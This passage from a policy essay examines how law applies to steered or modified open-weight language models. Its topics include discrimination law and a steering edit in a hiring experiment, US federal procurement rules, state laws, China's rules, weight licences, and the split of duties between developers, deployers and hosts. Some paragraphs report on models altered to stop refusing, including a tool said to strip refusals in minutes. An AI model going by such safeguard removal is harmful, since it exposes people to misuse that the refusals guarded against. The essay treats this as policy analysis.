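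### Whether equal treatment is enough

Discrimination law already applies to the company, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable. EU equality law and Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act both prohibit treating applicants worse because of their race or sex. Both can also prohibit a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. US law calls this disparate impact.

Affine concept editing mainly addresses unequal treatment. In one version of the hiring experiment, Mistral's acceptance rate for White applicants was under 75% of its rate for Black applicants. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible disparate impact. After the edit, the ratio was above 95%.

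However, real applicants' CVs differ, unlike the identical ones used here. If the model prefers people without career breaks, it may reject more women even when it ignores gender. The edit would not correct this, and the employer would have to show that the preference was relevant to the job. An executive order of April 2025 directed US agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

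The edit itself might also violate Title VII, which forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. Affine concept editing changes the model's activations for each applicant by an amount that depends on a measure of race, so an applicant who lost a place after the edit could argue that it is such an adjustment. The employer could reply that the edit applies one rule to everyone and removes the influence of race before the model reaches a result. The employer's argument seems stronger, but a company should not assume that the edit is lawful just because it is meant to be fair.

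New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit must give results for race and sex separately and for combinations of the two. Karvonen and Marks did not report results for the combinations.

### Selling a steered model to the US government

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order might therefore allow a disclosed political prompt but not a hidden steering vector with the same effect.

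The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test results;
- guidance for users;
- a way to report answers that violate the principles.

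The original developer usually supplies the first two. If the company in the example sold its hiring tool to a federal agency, it might meet much of this minimum with Alibaba's documents for Qwen, which describe the model before steering.

An agency can request more information if its planned use calls for it, including system prompts, the results of political bias tests and a list of changes made to comply with another government's rules, which would cover Chinese censorship. It can also ask a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose what it added to change the model's answers. The memo's examples are classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and filters. Steering vectors are not listed, but the wording is broad enough to include them. A vendor that received no such request could leave steering vectors out of its disclosures.

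The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to take into account that a reseller may know little about a model and that the developer may not cooperate. It also tells them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where they can. A reseller of an open-weight model has the weights and can run its own tests without the developer's help, so it has less excuse than a reseller of a closed model for not knowing how its product behaves.

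Agencies don't have to apply the rules to a model they acquire under a free, open-source licence, though they should still check it before use. So an agency that downloads Qwen itself faces lighter requirements than one that pays a contractor for a steered version. The rules also exclude national security systems and a contractor's incidental use of AI for administration. A defence supplier that used the tool to screen its own job applicants would probably not have to disclose this under the rules.

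Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memo does not prohibit any particular model. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. However, agencies can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) has applied the policy to new contracts and contract modifications that involve AI. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

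### Congress and the states

Congress has paid more attention to modified models that no longer refuse requests. WXXI News reports that in late April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre, demonstrated such models to members of the House of Representatives. Representative Andy Ogles, a Republican, said the most frightening part was how easily people could get the software. The demonstration did not change anyone's legal duties. Any law aimed at these models would need to carefully define a modified safeguard, because steering a model to produce a different format can also weaken its refusals.

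Some state laws already mention those who modify AI systems. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, so modifying a system does not by itself make someone liable.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, used risk rather than the EU's compute test. Someone who intentionally and substantially modified an AI system counted as a developer if the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. A steering vector could meet this definition however little compute it took. But a company might not know whether it had become a developer until it had tested the modified system thoroughly. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, so its definition is more useful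 as an example of an alternative approach than as a guide to companies' current duties.

### China's rules and published weights

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. It also requires measures to prevent discrimination, including by ethnicity, sex and age, and to make output more accurate. In the cases that Pan and Xu documented, the demands for political conformity and accuracy conflict.

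Article 2 limits the rules to services offered to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies and researchers that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The Measures do not mention published weights, but a developer that only released weights abroad would appear to fall outside them. The company in the example would also appear to fall outside them if it used the tool only internally, even to screen applicants in Shanghai.

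Chinese developers nevertheless publish censored weights, probably because many also run public chatbots in China, and training one model for both purposes is cheaper than maintaining two. The law can therefore shape a model's defaults worldwide without applying to the people who download it. A German company that removes the censorship from Qwen and runs the model in Germany does not violate Article 4, but it would have to comply if it offered the same chatbot to the public in China.

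### What developers' licences can achieve

Developers can also set conditions in a licence. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences allow almost any use or modification. Apache 2.0 requires people who distribute changed files to say that they changed them, but this doesn't apply to a company that keeps a steering vector on its own server, because it isn't distributing anything.

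Meta's Llama licences are stricter. They prohibit unlawful discrimination in employment and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a user limit disqualifies a model from the AI Act's open-source exemption, although reasonable safety restrictions may be allowed. Google's terms for Gemma 3 prohibit certain uses and require anyone who distributes the model or offers it as a hosted service to impose the same restrictions on its users.

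These licence conditions are hard to enforce. The developer usually cannot see how other people use the model on their own computers, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, because an automated process produces them, so a developer may have to rely on contract law against people who got their copies from someone else. A licence works best against an identifiable company with something to lose. Even then, the developer decides whether to sue, and a rejected applicant normally cannot enforce a licence between two other parties.

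### Developers, deployers or hosts

The argument for placing duties on developers is that they know how they trained the model and can act before anyone downloads it. They need to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data only once to protect against many later misuses. But developers cannot foresee every modification. In the hiring experiment, for example, the racial gaps depended on details in the prompt, and no developer can test every job description in advance. Making developers broadly liable for what others do could also discourage companies from releasing weights at all.

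The EU's new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent shows one way to divide responsibility between providers and deployers. Providers are responsible if a system can foreseeably produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for that purpose, including by circumventing its safeguards. It can be hard to decide which modifications are significant. According to WXXI News, a tool called Heretic can remove a language model's refusals in minutes with two lines of typed instructions. If a similar tool worked on an image model, the change would be technically deep but easy to make, so a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about who was responsible.

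Deployers are better placed to prevent bias in hiring. They choose the job description, the prompt and the steering strength, and they can test all of these together on real applications. They can also keep records of what they changed. These records matter because, as Camargo shows, no one can tell from the answers alone whether a bias came from the model or from the deployer's software. If applicants had to prove which one caused it, many valid claims would fail. However, a small employer may have neither the expertise to test a model nor any way to get information from a developer abroad. Duties on deployers also do little about anonymous individuals who run models at home.

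Hosting platforms are attractive to regulators because there are few of them. According to WXXI News, the International AI Safety Report notes that sites such as Hugging Face can restrict models made specifically for harmful purposes. But the same modified model can help a police trainer or a criminal, and a platform cannot tell from the file alone who will use it. Removed files may also just reappear elsewhere. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, is already working to keep it available if platforms take such models down. He argues that restrictions would leave unrestricted AI only to the powerful. A rule on platforms would make little difference to the hiring company, because its steering vector never passes through one.
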